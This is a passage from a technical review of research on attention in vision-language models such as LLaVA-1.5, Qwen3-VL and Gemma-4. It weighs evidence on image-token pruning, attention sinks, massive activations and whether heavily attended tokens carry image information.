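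The study also covers only answer generation, so it would miss any image information that moved into the question tokens while the model processed the prompt.

### The anchor hypothesis and its precedents

Chen and colleagues argue that because images are highly redundant, the model can gather the features relevant to the instruction onto a few anchor tokens in the shallow layers. In the deep layers, they say, it attends to these anchors, which are not image tokens themselves, and mostly no longer needs the image tokens. Their direct evidence is a set of attention maps from one response. In the deep layers, the maps show strong vertical lines, which means that every token the model writes attends strongly to certain tokens in the system prompt.

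They borrowed the idea from work on text. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied how language models classify a text using a few solved examples in the prompt, such as a film review followed by the label "Positive". They multiplied attention weights by gradients to estimate which connections mattered. In early layers, the important connections ran from the words of each review to its label, and in later layers from the labels to the position where the model produces its answer.

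Wang and colleagues tested the first half of this account by stopping the label words from attending to the preceding text. Doing this in the first five of GPT2-XL's 48 layers changed the model's predictions markedly. Doing it in the last five layers had little effect, as did isolating randomly chosen words instead. The evidence for the second half is mainly a correlation. In deep layers, the model tended to choose the label that received more attention from the final position. But they also replaced the worked examples with the stored vectors of the anchors alone, and accuracy fell only a little, which suggests that those vectors held most of the information the model used.

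In a study of hallucination, *OPERA*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) found a related pattern in long image descriptions. Some tokens in the generated text drew strong attention from everything that followed. These were often full stops or quotation marks, which mean little in themselves. Huang and colleagues call them summary tokens and suppose that they collect information from the preceding sequence. They argue that this contributes to hallucination because a single token cannot hold everything in the image. Later words then rely on the summary and on common word associations, so "road" in one sentence leads to "cars" in the next whether or not the picture has any.

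Across 5,000 photographs, hallucinated objects became more frequent as summary tokens accumulated, and hallucinations often began within ten tokens of a summary token. This correlation may not be causal, because summary tokens also accumulate as a description gets longer, and late in a long description the model may already have mentioned everything obvious and started guessing. Huang and colleagues reduced hallucination by penalising candidate sentences that show the pattern, but the penalty changes which words the model writes and doesn't reveal what the summary tokens contained.

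In both precedents, the anchors come after the material they are supposed to summarise. A label follows its review, and the full stops follow the image.

### The system prompt comes before the image

In LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, the system prompt comes first, followed by the image and then the user's question, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Under the causal mask, system-prompt tokens can attend only to text, so their vectors are the same in every layer whatever the image. The 85 per cent of deep-layer attention that goes to the system prompt therefore cannot be attention to image anchors.

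This is an inference from the architecture, not an experimental result, but there is little reason to doubt it. The amount of attention on the system prompt can still vary with the image, because it depends on the query of the receiving token, which may already contain image information. A head could, for example, attend less to the system prompt when the image contains a relevant patch. The information then comes from the receiving token, while the system prompt supplies the same value vectors for every image. The argument would not apply to a model that places the image first, or to one like PaliGemma that drops the causal mask for the whole input.

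When Chen and colleagues removed the first half of the system prompt, the model's score on Nocaps, a captioning test, fell from about 100 to 17.5, and on two other benchmarks the model no longer produced usable answers. The model clearly needs those tokens, but it can need them even if they store nothing about the image. Removing heavily attended tokens also inflates all the remaining attention weights, by a factor of 6.7 if the tokens removed held the full 85 per cent of attention. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026) describes such tokens as attention sinks, which sit at fixed early positions and carry little meaning, but which a language model needs to keep its attention stable.

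An image anchor must come after the patches it reads from, so it could be a question token, a generated token or a later image token, though the anchor hypothesis excludes later image tokens. In the deep layers, all three kinds of token share the remaining 15 per cent of attention. The figure of over 80 per cent in *LLaVA-Mini* doesn't show how much attention goes to possible anchors, because it combines the user's question, which could hold image information, with the system prompt, which could not.

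Chen and colleagues also pruned the instruction tokens, and accuracy on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs, dropped from 78.5 to 56.5. The drop could mean that some of those tokens were anchors, but they also contain the question, and losing part of it would lower accuracy anyway.

### Pruning as a test of the hypothesis

The study became influential for showing that LLaVA-1.5 can do without many of its image tokens. Its pruning method, FastV, discards the least-attended image tokens after layer 2. With half of the image tokens removed, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.7 on four benchmarks, against 69.8 with all of them, and needed 55 per cent of the computation. The average fell to 67.1 with three quarters removed and to 55.2 with nine tenths removed.

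This is consistent with the anchor hypothesis, because discarding tokens should do no harm if they have already passed on their information. But it should also do no harm if the surviving tokens contain the same information, or if the benchmark questions require little from the image.

Chen and colleagues' own experiments gave some evidence for these alternatives. When they dropped half the image tokens after layer 2, choosing them at random instead of by attention rank lowered captioning scores by less than two points and A-OKVQA accuracy by 0.2. They also tried discarding a random half before the language model started, so that no later token could have read them, and the average score was still 69.0.

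Their results with heavier pruning are harder to interpret. Randomly removing 90% of the tokens before the first layer gave a Nocaps score of only 7, compared with 72.1 when FastV removed as many after layer 2. On Flickr30k, which also tests captioning, random removal scored higher than FastV (53.2 against 43.7). The two methods differ in both when they prune and how they choose tokens, so these comparisons can't show how much the first two layers contributed.

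In *Feather the Throttle*, Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024) separated the two using a similar model. In the first run, they used FastV to select a quarter of the image tokens to keep after layer 3. In the second, they gave the language model only those same tokens from the start, so the discarded tokens had no chance to pass on information in the early layers. If this early transfer explained the good scores, the second run should have been clearly worse, but on every benchmark the scores differed little or not at all.

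Their figures allow a similar comparison at layer 8, for tasks in which the model must locate an object from a description. They used a version of the ranking that ignores token position. On RefCOCO, a standard test of this kind, the model scored 29.2 when it discarded tokens after eight layers and 29.8 when it received only the surviving tokens from the start. The model had access to the other three quarters of the image for eight layers, but this didn't improve its score.

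These results count against early transfer as the reason pruning does so little damage. Anchors could still play a role, because question tokens might collect information from the remaining image tokens, perhaps in later layers. Zhang and colleagues removed all image tokens from different groups of layers in LLaVA-1.5 and found that removing them in the early layers destroyed the model's visual understanding, while removing them in the last layers hardly mattered. This means the useful information had left the image positions by the last layers, but the experiment cannot show whether it went to the question tokens or straight to the position that produces the answer.

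### Does attention pick out the important patches?

In early layers, FastV's ranking mostly selects patches from the bottom of the image rather than the patches that matter, so we can learn little from its success. When Endo and colleagues kept a quarter of the tokens after layer 3, the average remaining token was 80.7 per cent of the way down the image.

They trace this to rotary position embeddings, which the language model uses to encode word order. These embeddings tend to give lower attention scores to more distant tokens, which is sensible for text. But image patches enter row by row from the top, and in their runs FastV ranks them by the attention they get from the last text token, although the original paper describes an average over all other tokens. The bottom rows are closest to the last text token and score higher for this reason alone.

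When Endo and colleagues left the position scheme out of the ranking, the average score on locating objects rose from 5.9 to 16.7. A regular grid of patches, chosen without attention weights, scored 28.0. When they pruned after layer 8, the attention ranking without the position scheme scored 27.3, the grid 30.3 and a combination of the two 35.6. So once the position effect is gone, attention does contain some information about which patches matter, and more in later layers.

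Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared FastV with random selection on LLaVA-1.5-7B over eight benchmarks. These are the shares of the full model's performance that each method preserved:

| Method | 144 of 576 tokens kept | 64 of 576 tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Highest attention (FastV) | 89.8% | 78.2% |
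| Highest attention within local windows | 93.2% | 87.2% |
| Lowest attention | 70.8% | 61.8% |

Random selection beat attention ranking at both sizes. Forcing FastV to choose tokens from every part of the image recovered much of the difference, which is consistent with position being the cause. But keeping the tokens with the lowest attention did far worse than both random selection and the usual ranking, so the attention weights do carry some information. Part of that gap may also come from position, because when Wen and colleagues reverse a ranking that favours the bottom of the image, it favours the top.

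Other pruning methods use attention weights from the vision encoder. Many encoders have an extra token meant to summarise the whole picture, and these methods keep the patches it attends to most. *SinkPruner* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest-ranked patches are a few tokens with abnormally long vectors, about 1 per cent of the total. Most come from uniform background such as sky or walls, and their vectors are nearly identical. LLaVA-1.5 has about six of these tokens, which would make up almost a tenth of the total if only 64 were kept. SinkPruner averages them into a single token and chooses the rest by a mixture of attention and similarity. It preserves 96.5 per cent of the model's performance with 89 per cent of the image tokens removed.

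Attention ranking works even less well when a prompt contains several images. *RI-Prune* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) reports that images in the middle of the sequence receive too little attention, and that the differences between images fade as their number grows. It also measures how individual image tokens affect the score of the correct answer, first by blanking out a single token and then by blanking out all the others. By both measures, the tokens that FastV selected were only marginally more useful than randomly selected ones. However, blanking out a single token underrates tokens that show the same thing as others.

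### Redundancy

That weakness of single-token deletion also explains why pruning can succeed without anchors. Suppose ten image tokens each contain enough to identify the cat. Dropping half of all tokens at random removes all ten in about one image in 1,000, and dropping three quarters does so in about one in 18. The model will nearly always recognise the cat, even if no other token has stored anything about it. Random pruning is much more likely to remove something essential when a small printed word spreads over three tokens and the model needs all of them. The chance that all three survive is one in eight when half the tokens are dropped, and one in 64 when three quarters are dropped.

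Removing image tokens hurt performance most on tests that required reading text or locating objects. Endo and colleagues found that removing three quarters of the tokens after layer 3 reduced performance by 0.1 to 7.9 per cent on most benchmarks. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, the loss was 42 per cent, and on the four tests of locating objects it was 86 to 91 per cent. *S²Prune* (2026) reports the same contrast for FastV on LLaVA-OneVision, a newer model. With 160 of 729 tokens left, the score on MMMU's exam-style questions fell only from 45.3 to 44.3, while the score on OCRBench, a test of reading text, halved from 49.7 to 24.9.

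If anchors had collected the image's contents in the first layers, they should have protected the model against such losses. One could amend the hypothesis to say that anchors hold only a rough summary, but it would then predict much the same results as redundancy does, and we couldn't use pruning scores to tell the two apart.

Poor token selection also accounts for much of the damage. In *How Much Can We Prune?*, Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026) searched for the best subset of tokens for each image, which took about half an hour on a high-end GPU. They started with no tokens and repeatedly added the one that most raised the probability of correct answers to a sample of questions about the image. They then used the same subset for all test questions about that image. Across 180 images, a fifth of the tokens preserved 96 per cent of full performance, compared with 83 per cent for the best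 existing method. The figure was still 91 per cent when they repeated the search without questions that resembled those in the test.

The experiment removes the other tokens before the language model starts, so no anchor inside the language model can have collected information from them. The surviving tokens may still contain information from the missing patches, because the vision encoder has already mixed information across patches. The experiment therefore shows only that most image tokens are dispensable once the encoder has finished. The model might still need more than a fifth of the photograph to answer.

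## Do the most attended tokens pass on any information?

Like the system prompt, a few image patches tend to draw heavy attention whatever the user asks. In most models where researchers have measured what such tokens contribute, they add very little or add the same thing for every input. Google's Gemma-4 models are an exception.

### Attention sinks in language models

Xiao and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models give a large share of their attention to the first tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean, and called this an attention sink. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that in GPT2-Medium the first token received 52 per cent of all attention and was the most attended token in 76 per cent of all pairings of a head with an attending token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, adds that a token is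 a sink only if it receives heavy attention that is out of proportion to what it contributes.

The first token attracts heavy attention almost regardless of its content. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30 per cent of its attention on average. In LLaMA2-7B, from which LLaVA-1.5's language model is derived, 92 per cent of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 90 per cent did on random strings of tokens. When the input was a single token repeated 64 times, the figure fell to zero. All positions then have identical vectors, so each has the features of a sink and attention spreads out among them.

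Sink tokens also have a few entries in their residual-stream vectors that are thousands of times larger than the typical entry, according to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In LLaMA2-7B, these massive activations always occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median entry is 0.2. These activations appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

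When Sun and colleagues set just four of these numbers to zero, LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five language tests fell from 69 to 37 per cent. When they instead replaced each number with its average over 100 other texts, accuracy stayed at 69 per cent. The model needs these numbers, but they hold no information about the particular text, since constants work just as well.

From layer 3 on, attention in LLaMA2-7B concentrates on the tokens with massive activations. In the notation used earlier, with *C* for the set of sink tokens, a head's output splits into two parts:

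$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\in C}\alpha_{ij}f_j+\sum_{j\notin C}\alpha_{ij}f_j$$

Sun and colleagues found that the first part is almost the same for every receiving token and very similar across inputs. It works like a bias, the constant that many neural network layers add to their output.

This probably explains much of what Chen and colleagues measured in LLaVA-1.5, because both of LLaMA2-7B's sink positions, the first token and the first full stop, fall within the system prompt. It would also explain why the model broke down when they removed half of that prompt.

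### How a short key attracts so much attention

A sink's residual vector is very long, but its keys and values are short. Each layer normalises the vector before it computes keys and values, and Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B both come out much shorter for the first token than for others. A short value keeps the contribution down. A short key ought to attract less attention, since the score is a product of lengths and an angle:

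$$q_i\cdot k_j=\|q_i\|\,\|k_j\|\cos(q_i,k_j)$$

The sink's key is short, but its small angle to the query makes up for that. Suppose a query has length 5 and 99 ordinary keys have length 4 and a cosine of −0.1 with the query, while the sink's key has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6. Leaving out the scaling factor, the ordinary tokens score −2 and the sink scores 3. After exponentiation, the sink gets 148 times the weight of any other token and takes 60 per cent of the attention. Queries from very different words all lie at a small angle to the sink's key, so it receives attention from nearly every position.

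### Why models develop sinks

The most common explanation starts from the rule that attention weights sum to 1. A head may specialise in something that most texts lack at most positions, such as an opening bracket that still needs closing. The head must still distribute its attention at those positions, and a token with a value near zero can absorb that attention without affecting the output, as the comma did in the earlier example.

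Gu and colleagues tested this account by training small language models with altered attention. In one version, every head had an extra learnable key, paired with a value fixed at zero. The extra key became a sink in 73 per cent of heads and the first token in none, and the model predicted text as well as before. So these heads gave much of their attention to something that adds nothing. When they made the fixed value a long vector instead, the sink returned to the first token.

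They also replaced softmax with a function that computes each weight separately, so the weights no longer had to sum to 1. The share of heads with a sink dropped from 18 per cent to below 1 per cent, but rose to 30 per cent when they made the new weights sum to 1. At a billion parameters, the models without this constraint still had almost no sinks, though they predicted text slightly less well.

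Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, explain why it would be useful for a head to add almost nothing. Attention mixes the vectors of different tokens, and in a deep model with a long input, too much mixing would make the tokens hard to tell apart. A head that puts most of its attention on a sink leaves the receiving token nearly unchanged. This is compatible with the first explanation, because the sum-to-one rule forces a head to put its attention somewhere, and the risk of too much mixing makes a token with a small value vector a good place for it.

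It is less clear whether sinks need massive activations. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the first attention layer sets the first token apart from later ones, and a few feed-forward neurons then lengthen its vector. But Gu and colleagues' models with the extra key had sinks without massive activations. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 models without normalisation, the first token's vector stays at an ordinary length, yet some preference for that token may remain. A method that finds sinks by looking for massive activations could therefore miss some.

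### Sinks among the image tokens

Kang and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention to images. For the words "knife" and "cup", the model attended to different relevant patches, but it also attended to the same few patches that showed neither object. Unlike the relevant patches, these had massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533, the same two that Sun and colleagues had found in LLaMA2-7B.

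Kang and colleagues turned this into a detector. They divide a token's entries in the sink dimensions by the root mean square of its whole vector, and call the token a sink if the larger result is at least 20. Each model has its own sink dimensions, which come from the language model it was built on. The same dimensions mark text sinks and visual sinks, so Kang and colleagues suggest that the vision-language model inherits the mechanism from its language model. (Some heavily attended tokens already stand out when they leave the vision encoder.)

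Visual sinks lie mostly in the background, but so do most image tokens. In one set of photographs with outlined objects, 90.5 per cent of sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9 per cent of all image tokens. In a second set, the figures were 93.7 and 90.5 per cent. These differences are too small to identify a sink by its location.

To find out whether the model uses these tokens, Kang and colleagues applied attention knockout to LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a set of questions about whether a given object is in a photograph. Preventing text tokens from attending to the visual sinks hardly changed the score, while blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it considerably. The vectors that the sinks contributed through attention were also much smaller in norm than those from other image tokens, even though the sinks had larger attention weights.

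The harm from random blocking is surprising, because Chen and colleagues discarded half of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens at random with hardly any loss in performance. The procedure may explain some of the harm, since Kang and colleagues drew new random tokens at every layer, so their control affected many more patches than the sink condition did. They acknowledge this inconsistency, and also that knockout puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. The finding that blocking sinks does little is more secure, because it doesn't depend on the control and the contribution measurements agree with it.

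### Reusing the sinks' attention

If sinks contribute so little, moving attention from them to other tokens might help. Kang and colleagues' method, Visual Attention Redistribution, moves 60 per cent of the attention on sink tokens to the image tokens that are not sinks, in proportion to their existing weights. It does this only in heads that give at least 20 per cent of their attention to the image and direct enough of that to tokens other than sinks. The minimum for this second share is between 50 and 90 per cent, depending on the type of task.

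Suppose a head gives 0.50 of its attention to the first token of the prompt, which is a text sink, 0.05 to visual sinks, 0.35 to other patches and 0.10 to the words of the question. Ordinary patches receive 0.35 of the 0.40 that goes to the image, or 88 per cent, so the head qualifies for most tasks. The method takes 60 per cent of the 0.55 on the two kinds of sink, which is 0.33, and adds it to the ordinary patches, raising them from 0.35 to 0.68. The text sink supplies 0.30 of that 0.33. This is typical of the selected heads, because the selection rule excludes heads in which visual sinks hold much of the attention. The method therefore mostly moves attention from text to image, and its results are weak evidence about visual sinks.

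Kang and colleagues report higher scores for all six models they tested, on all 16 benchmarks. Most gains were small. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on POPE rose from 84.8 to 85.9, and the VQA 2.0 score rose from 78.5 to 78.6. The score on VizWiz, which consists of questions from blind people about their own photographs, rose more, from 50.0 to 53.7. Qwen2-VL-7B, a newer model, gained 2.3 points on VizWiz but only 0.2 on GQA, a test of reasoning about scenes. The researchers chose the method's settings using a tenth of the questions from some of these benchmarks, which may have inflated the smaller gains a little.

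When attention was moved from sinks to the image in every head of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model could no longer produce answers, and its scores on three benchmarks fell to 0.0. Most heads apparently need to attend to sinks, as one would expect if sinks let a head add little to the residual stream when it has nothing relevant to add. If such a head is forced to attend to the image, it adds output that later layers have not learned to handle.

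### A visual sink copies the text sink's key

In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) investigated what makes an image token a sink. They studied ten models from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Pixtral and Gemma-4), mainly on V\*, a set of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs. V\* marks each object with a box that covers 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of the image tokens. They defined a visual sink as an image token outside this box that receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly over the image.

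Seven of the ten models had strong sinks. At the layer where the sinks were strongest, one to five tokens per image received between a quarter and four fifths of all attention on the image. The language model seems to affect sink strength more than the vision encoder does. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same encoder but different language models, and sinks received 2 per cent of the in-image attention in the first and 24 per cent in the second. This is only one pair of models, and they may also differ in training.

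For each model, Zhang and colleagues identified the text sink, the text token that receives the most attention from the question. They then measured whether an image token's key points in the same direction as the text sink's key, after subtracting the average image key from both:

$$\tilde c_j=\frac{(k_j-\bar k)\cdot(k_t-\bar k)}{\|k_j-\bar k\|\;\|k_t-\bar k\|}$$

Here *k<sub>t</sub>* is the text sink's key and *k̄* is the average key of all image tokens. The centred cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Four of the models have sinks and attend to the full prompt in every layer. In these models, the typical image sink had a value between 0.95 and 1.00, while most other image tokens were near 0.

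The centred cosine detected sinks with an AUC of at least 0.99 in all seven models. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sink scores higher than a randomly chosen other token, so guessing would give 0.5. The length of the residual vector, a stand-in for the massive-activation signature that Kang and colleagues used, worked in the Qwen3-based models and Pixtral, but its AUC was only 0.25 in one Gemma-4 model. A detector with an AUC of 0.99 can still make mistakes when an image has thousands of tokens and only a few sinks. In the Gemma-4 models, many ordinary tokens had higher centred cosines than the sinks did.

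A key aligned with the text sink's key attracts attention because, under the attention formula, a query with a high score for one will have a high score for the other, unless the second key is much shorter. The more informative finding is that visual sinks hardly ever arise in any other way. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the direction of the text sink's key plays a causal role in the four full-attention models. Removing that direction from the visual sinks' keys eliminated the attention they received, while removing a random direction made no difference. When the researchers gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens took 91 to 97 per cent of the attention on the image.

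### Removing the sinks

To remove sinks throughout a model, Zhang and colleagues edit the keys of image tokens whose centred cosine exceeds 0.5:

$$k_j\leftarrow k_j-\Big(k_j\cdot\hat u-\operatorname*{median}_{m}\,(k_m\cdot\hat u)\Big)\,\hat u$$

The vector *û* has length 1 and points along the text sink's key, and the median covers all image tokens. If a sink's key extends 8 units in that direction and the median image key extends 0.5, the edit subtracts 7.5 units. The rest of the key and the value stay the same, so attention can still pass the patch's content to other tokens. The edit uses the median rather than zero because Pixtral's image keys generally point away from the text sink, and a key with a component of zero would still stand out. The edit skips any layer where more than 2 per cent of the image tokens exceed the threshold.

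In the four full-attention models, the attention lost by the visual sinks returned to the text sink, whose share of the question's attention rose by 0.10 to 0.21. Attention on the object in question stayed the same. This is why the paper's title calls the sinks "borrowed". Softmax alone would produce much of this effect by rescaling the remaining weights. If a text sink holds 0.57 of the attention and the visual sinks lose 0.15, rescaling raises the text sink to 0.67 but a patch at 0.0010 only to 0.0012. The alignment of the keys is therefore better evidence of a shared mechanism than the return of the attention.

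The table gives the results for the seven models with sinks. The second column shows the sinks' share of the attention on the image. The third compares the length of their combined contribution with the length of the head's whole output. The last two show how the key edit changed accuracy and the probabilities for the first answer token (as a KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities don't change).

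| Model | Share of in-image attention | Contribution relative to output | Accuracy before and after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 0.11 | 73%, 73% | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 0.13 | 73%, 73% | 0.003 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 0.03 | 71%, 68% | 0.001 |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 0.16 | 50%, 50% | 0.002 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 1.20 | 68%, 65% | 0.531 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65% | 1.00 | 44%, 44% | 0.031 |
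| Gemma-4-E2B | 80% | 1.07 | 39%, 36% | 0.132 |

In the first four models, sinks received 29 to 77 per cent of the attention on the image but contributed only 3 to 16 per cent of the output vector's length. Their value vectors were less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's. They also pointed in much the same direction as the text sink's value vector, so what little they add mostly duplicates what the text sink adds.

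The text sink contributed far more, between 38 and 66 per cent of the output's length in these four models, because its attention weight is very large even though its value vector is short. But a large contribution doesn't necessarily carry information about the input. In Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral, the text sink is the first token, so the causal mask keeps its vector the same for every image and question.

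The edit did more harm in small models without strong sinks. Qwen3-VL-2B lost 7 points on V\* and 13 to 14 on another test with large images. In an early layer, the edit had created a new sink by shifting tokens that were only weakly aligned with the text sink. Restricting the edit to the upper three quarters of the layers brought accuracy on V\* back to within the normal variation between runs.

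### Gemma-4's sinks

In the Gemma-4 models, the visual sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, but their contribution is at least as long as the head's whole output. This is possible because other contributions partly cancel it. Without the sinks' contribution, the output points in a very different direction.

Zhang and colleagues trace this to the models' design. Most Gemma-4 layers use a sliding window, in which a token can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens. When a large image precedes the question, the question tokens can't attend to the text sink at the start of the prompt. A few image tokens seem to take its place.

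They tested this by shrinking the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261, so that the whole prompt fitted in the window. The text before the image then received 37 to 49 per cent of the question's attention in these layers, while the image's share fell from 51–60 per cent to 14–19 per cent. The most attended image token lost two thirds or more of its attention. This supports the explanation, but shrinking the image also makes it coarser, and the attention spread over the earlier text instead of returning to the text sink's position.

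Zhang and colleagues conclude that Gemma-4 reads its visual sinks. The contributions are strong evidence that these tokens matter to the layers in question, but they don't show that the tokens pass on anything about the image. The tokens might supply a constant, as text sinks do in other models. The key edit can't rule this out because, although it changed Gemma-4's output, it left most of the sinks' attention in place. In Gemma-4-E2B, the most attended image token's share only fell from 41 to 39 per cent. A better test would follow Sun and colleagues and replace the sinks' values with their average over many other images. If the answers stayed the same, the sinks would be supplying a constant.

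### What the sinks do to a heat map

Sinks can hide an object in the attention map even when they hardly affect the answer. When attention was averaged over the layers that Zhang and colleagues examined, the most attended image token in the four full-attention models never lay inside the box around the object. After the key edit, it lay inside the box in 16 to 72 per cent of the images, because the sinks no longer outranked the object, although the object itself had gained no attention.

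A simpler remedy is to erase the most attended patches from the map without changing the model, but this recovered less than half of the improvement in the Qwen3-based models. A threshold of 100 times the weight under uniform attention leaves some sinks, while a threshold of 10 times often erases the object too. In InternVL3-8B, which has no strong sinks, 85 per cent of the tokens above the higher threshold were inside the object's box. So a token's attention weight alone does not show whether it is a sink or part of the object.

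The choice of layer matters too. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most attended token of the unedited map lay in the box for 80 per cent of images at the best layer and for none at the layer with the strongest sinks. Song and Yoo (2026) describe a similar contrast in *SAGE*, using a photograph of a café. Middle layers attended to the menu board when the question was about the price of an espresso and to the clock when it was about the time, while early and late layers attended to nearly the same places for both questions. However, Song and Yoo count the top 5 per cent of image tokens by attention as sinks, and high attention alone doesn't show that a token contributes little.

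Zhang and colleagues then used the maps to choose which part of an image to show a model again while it reasons about a question in writing. When the model becomes uncertain about the next word, their method crops the most attended window from the original photograph, a third of the image's width and height, and inserts it into the reasoning as a second image. They chose the window using the raw map in one condition and the map after the key edit in the other. The model that wrote the answer was unedited in both.

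With Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*, crops based on the raw map missed the object in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for the cleaned map. The effect of cleaning depended on how strong the model's sinks were. In InternVL3.5-8B, whose sinks are weaker, cleaning reduced the miss rate only from 20 to 12 per cent. In Qwen3-VL-2B, which has no strong sinks, the miss rate rose from 18 to 24 per cent.

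The effect on answers was much smaller. Cropping from the raw map raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on V\* by 2.1 points and cropping from the cleaned map raised it by 3.7, a difference of three questions. Across all 28 combinations of model and benchmark tested with both maps, the average gains were 2.9 and 4.1 points. The cleaned map did significantly better in seven and significantly worse in none. This is good evidence that cleaning helps, but much of the gain must come from something else, since even poorly placed crops improved accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not compare these crops with ones inserted at random moments.

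### Does moving attention onto the image help?

Kang and colleagues improved their models by increasing attention to the image, but Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from a version of the same idea. They spread the attention on visual sinks over the other image tokens, once in all heads and once only in heads with more than half their attention on the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention on the object rose by a factor of up to 2.6, but accuracy did not improve. The answers also changed more often than under the key edit, which lets the attention return to the text sink.

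The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Kang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six older models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL | Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B |
| Source of the attention | Text sinks and visual sinks | Visual sinks only |
| Heads | Those that attend mostly to ordinary patches within the image | All, or those with over half their attention on the image |
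| Receiving tokens | Question and generated answer | Prompt only |
| Tasks | 16 varied benchmarks | Small objects in large photographs |
| Effect on accuracy | Mostly small gains | None |

Where the attention comes from and which heads are chosen probably matter most. Zhang and colleagues found that the heads with the strongest visual sinks paid the least attention to the object. Their test therefore moved attention mainly in heads that do not normally pick out objects. Sinks may even be why a head has over half of its attention on the image and so qualifies. Kang and colleagues excluded such heads and increased the weights in heads that already attended to relevant patches.

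The difference in where the attention was taken from may also explain why editing every head destroyed LLaVA-1.5's answers but did little harm to Qwen3-VL-8B's. In LLaVA-1.5, Kang and colleagues took attention away from the text sink, which most heads rely on, while Zhang and colleagues did not do so in Qwen3-VL-8B. The models also differ, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Song and Yoo also report gains from steering attention, but their method adds information from a separate vision model. It raises the attention scores of patches that this model marks as relevant and lowers the others, which multiplies the ratio of attention on a marked patch to attention on an unmarked one by about 1,100. With one of the three vision models they use, the marking depends on the question, so the language model gets help finding the relevant part of the image. Song and Yoo describe their main results,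 which use the layer that worked best for each benchmark, as an upper bound.

The two sets of results are compatible. More attention to relevant patches may help in heads that use them, even though the attention on visual sinks may not harm the model. To separate these effects, one could run Kang and colleagues' method twice on the same model and heads, taking an equal amount of attention from text sinks in one run and from visual sinks in the other.

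## Can a heavily attended image token hold a summary of the image?

In most models, the visual sinks that arise inside the language model contribute little. But some image tokens already stand out when they leave the vision encoder, and these could contain much more information about the image. The encoder usually has no causal mask, so every patch can attend to every other patch. A patch of empty sky can therefore enter the language model with information about a cat at the bottom of the photograph.

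### Background patches as storage

Darcet and colleagues reported in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that encoders use some patches to store information about the whole image. *When Sinks Help or Hurt* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises this line of work: a few patches, mostly in uninformative background, develop unusually long vectors that contain this information.

Darcet and colleagues gave the encoder registers, which are extra input tokens that don't represent any patch, and the registers took over the storage role from the background patches. Results then improved on tasks that need a good description of every location, such as outlining objects. This suggests that the background patches had described their own locations poorly while serving as storage. Jiang and colleagues later argued that registers need no training (*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*,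 2025), so they can be added to an already trained encoder.

### Sinks from the encoder and sinks from the language model

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, studied how the language model uses the long-vector patches. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most patches leave the encoder with a vector shorter than 60, but three to five per image have one longer than 100. While the model writes its answer, each of these sinks that come from the encoder gets about seven times as much attention as an ordinary image token.

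Sinks that arise in the encoder have their largest entries in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, while those that arise in the language model have massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533. The language model seems to acquire this response during training on images. In a model that Luo and colleagues trained, no dimension stood out while they trained only the connecting network, but one did soon after they began training the language model as well.

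Kang and colleagues searched only the language model's own sink dimensions, so their detector would mostly miss sinks that originate in the vision encoder. Their finding that the model hardly needs its visual sinks therefore provides little evidence about encoder sinks. Their method of moving attention from sinks to other image tokens may even have increased attention to encoder sinks, since it would have treated most of them as ordinary tokens.

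On average, a sink that formed in the image encoder received 1.13 per cent of the attention, a sink that formed in the language model 1.27 per cent, and any other image token 0.15 per cent. These appear to be shares of the attention on the image, because they add up to about 100 per cent over all 576 tokens. Four encoder sinks would then hold only about 4.5 per cent of that attention, although each receives more than seven times as much as an ordinary image token.

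### What the encoder-born sinks contain

Luo and colleagues first looked at attention maps inside the encoder. Patches from across the foreground or background attended to a sink, while the patches that attended to an ordinary token were mostly its neighbours. This is weak evidence that the sink holds a summary of the image, because it shows which patches read from the sink, not whether the sink has collected information from them.

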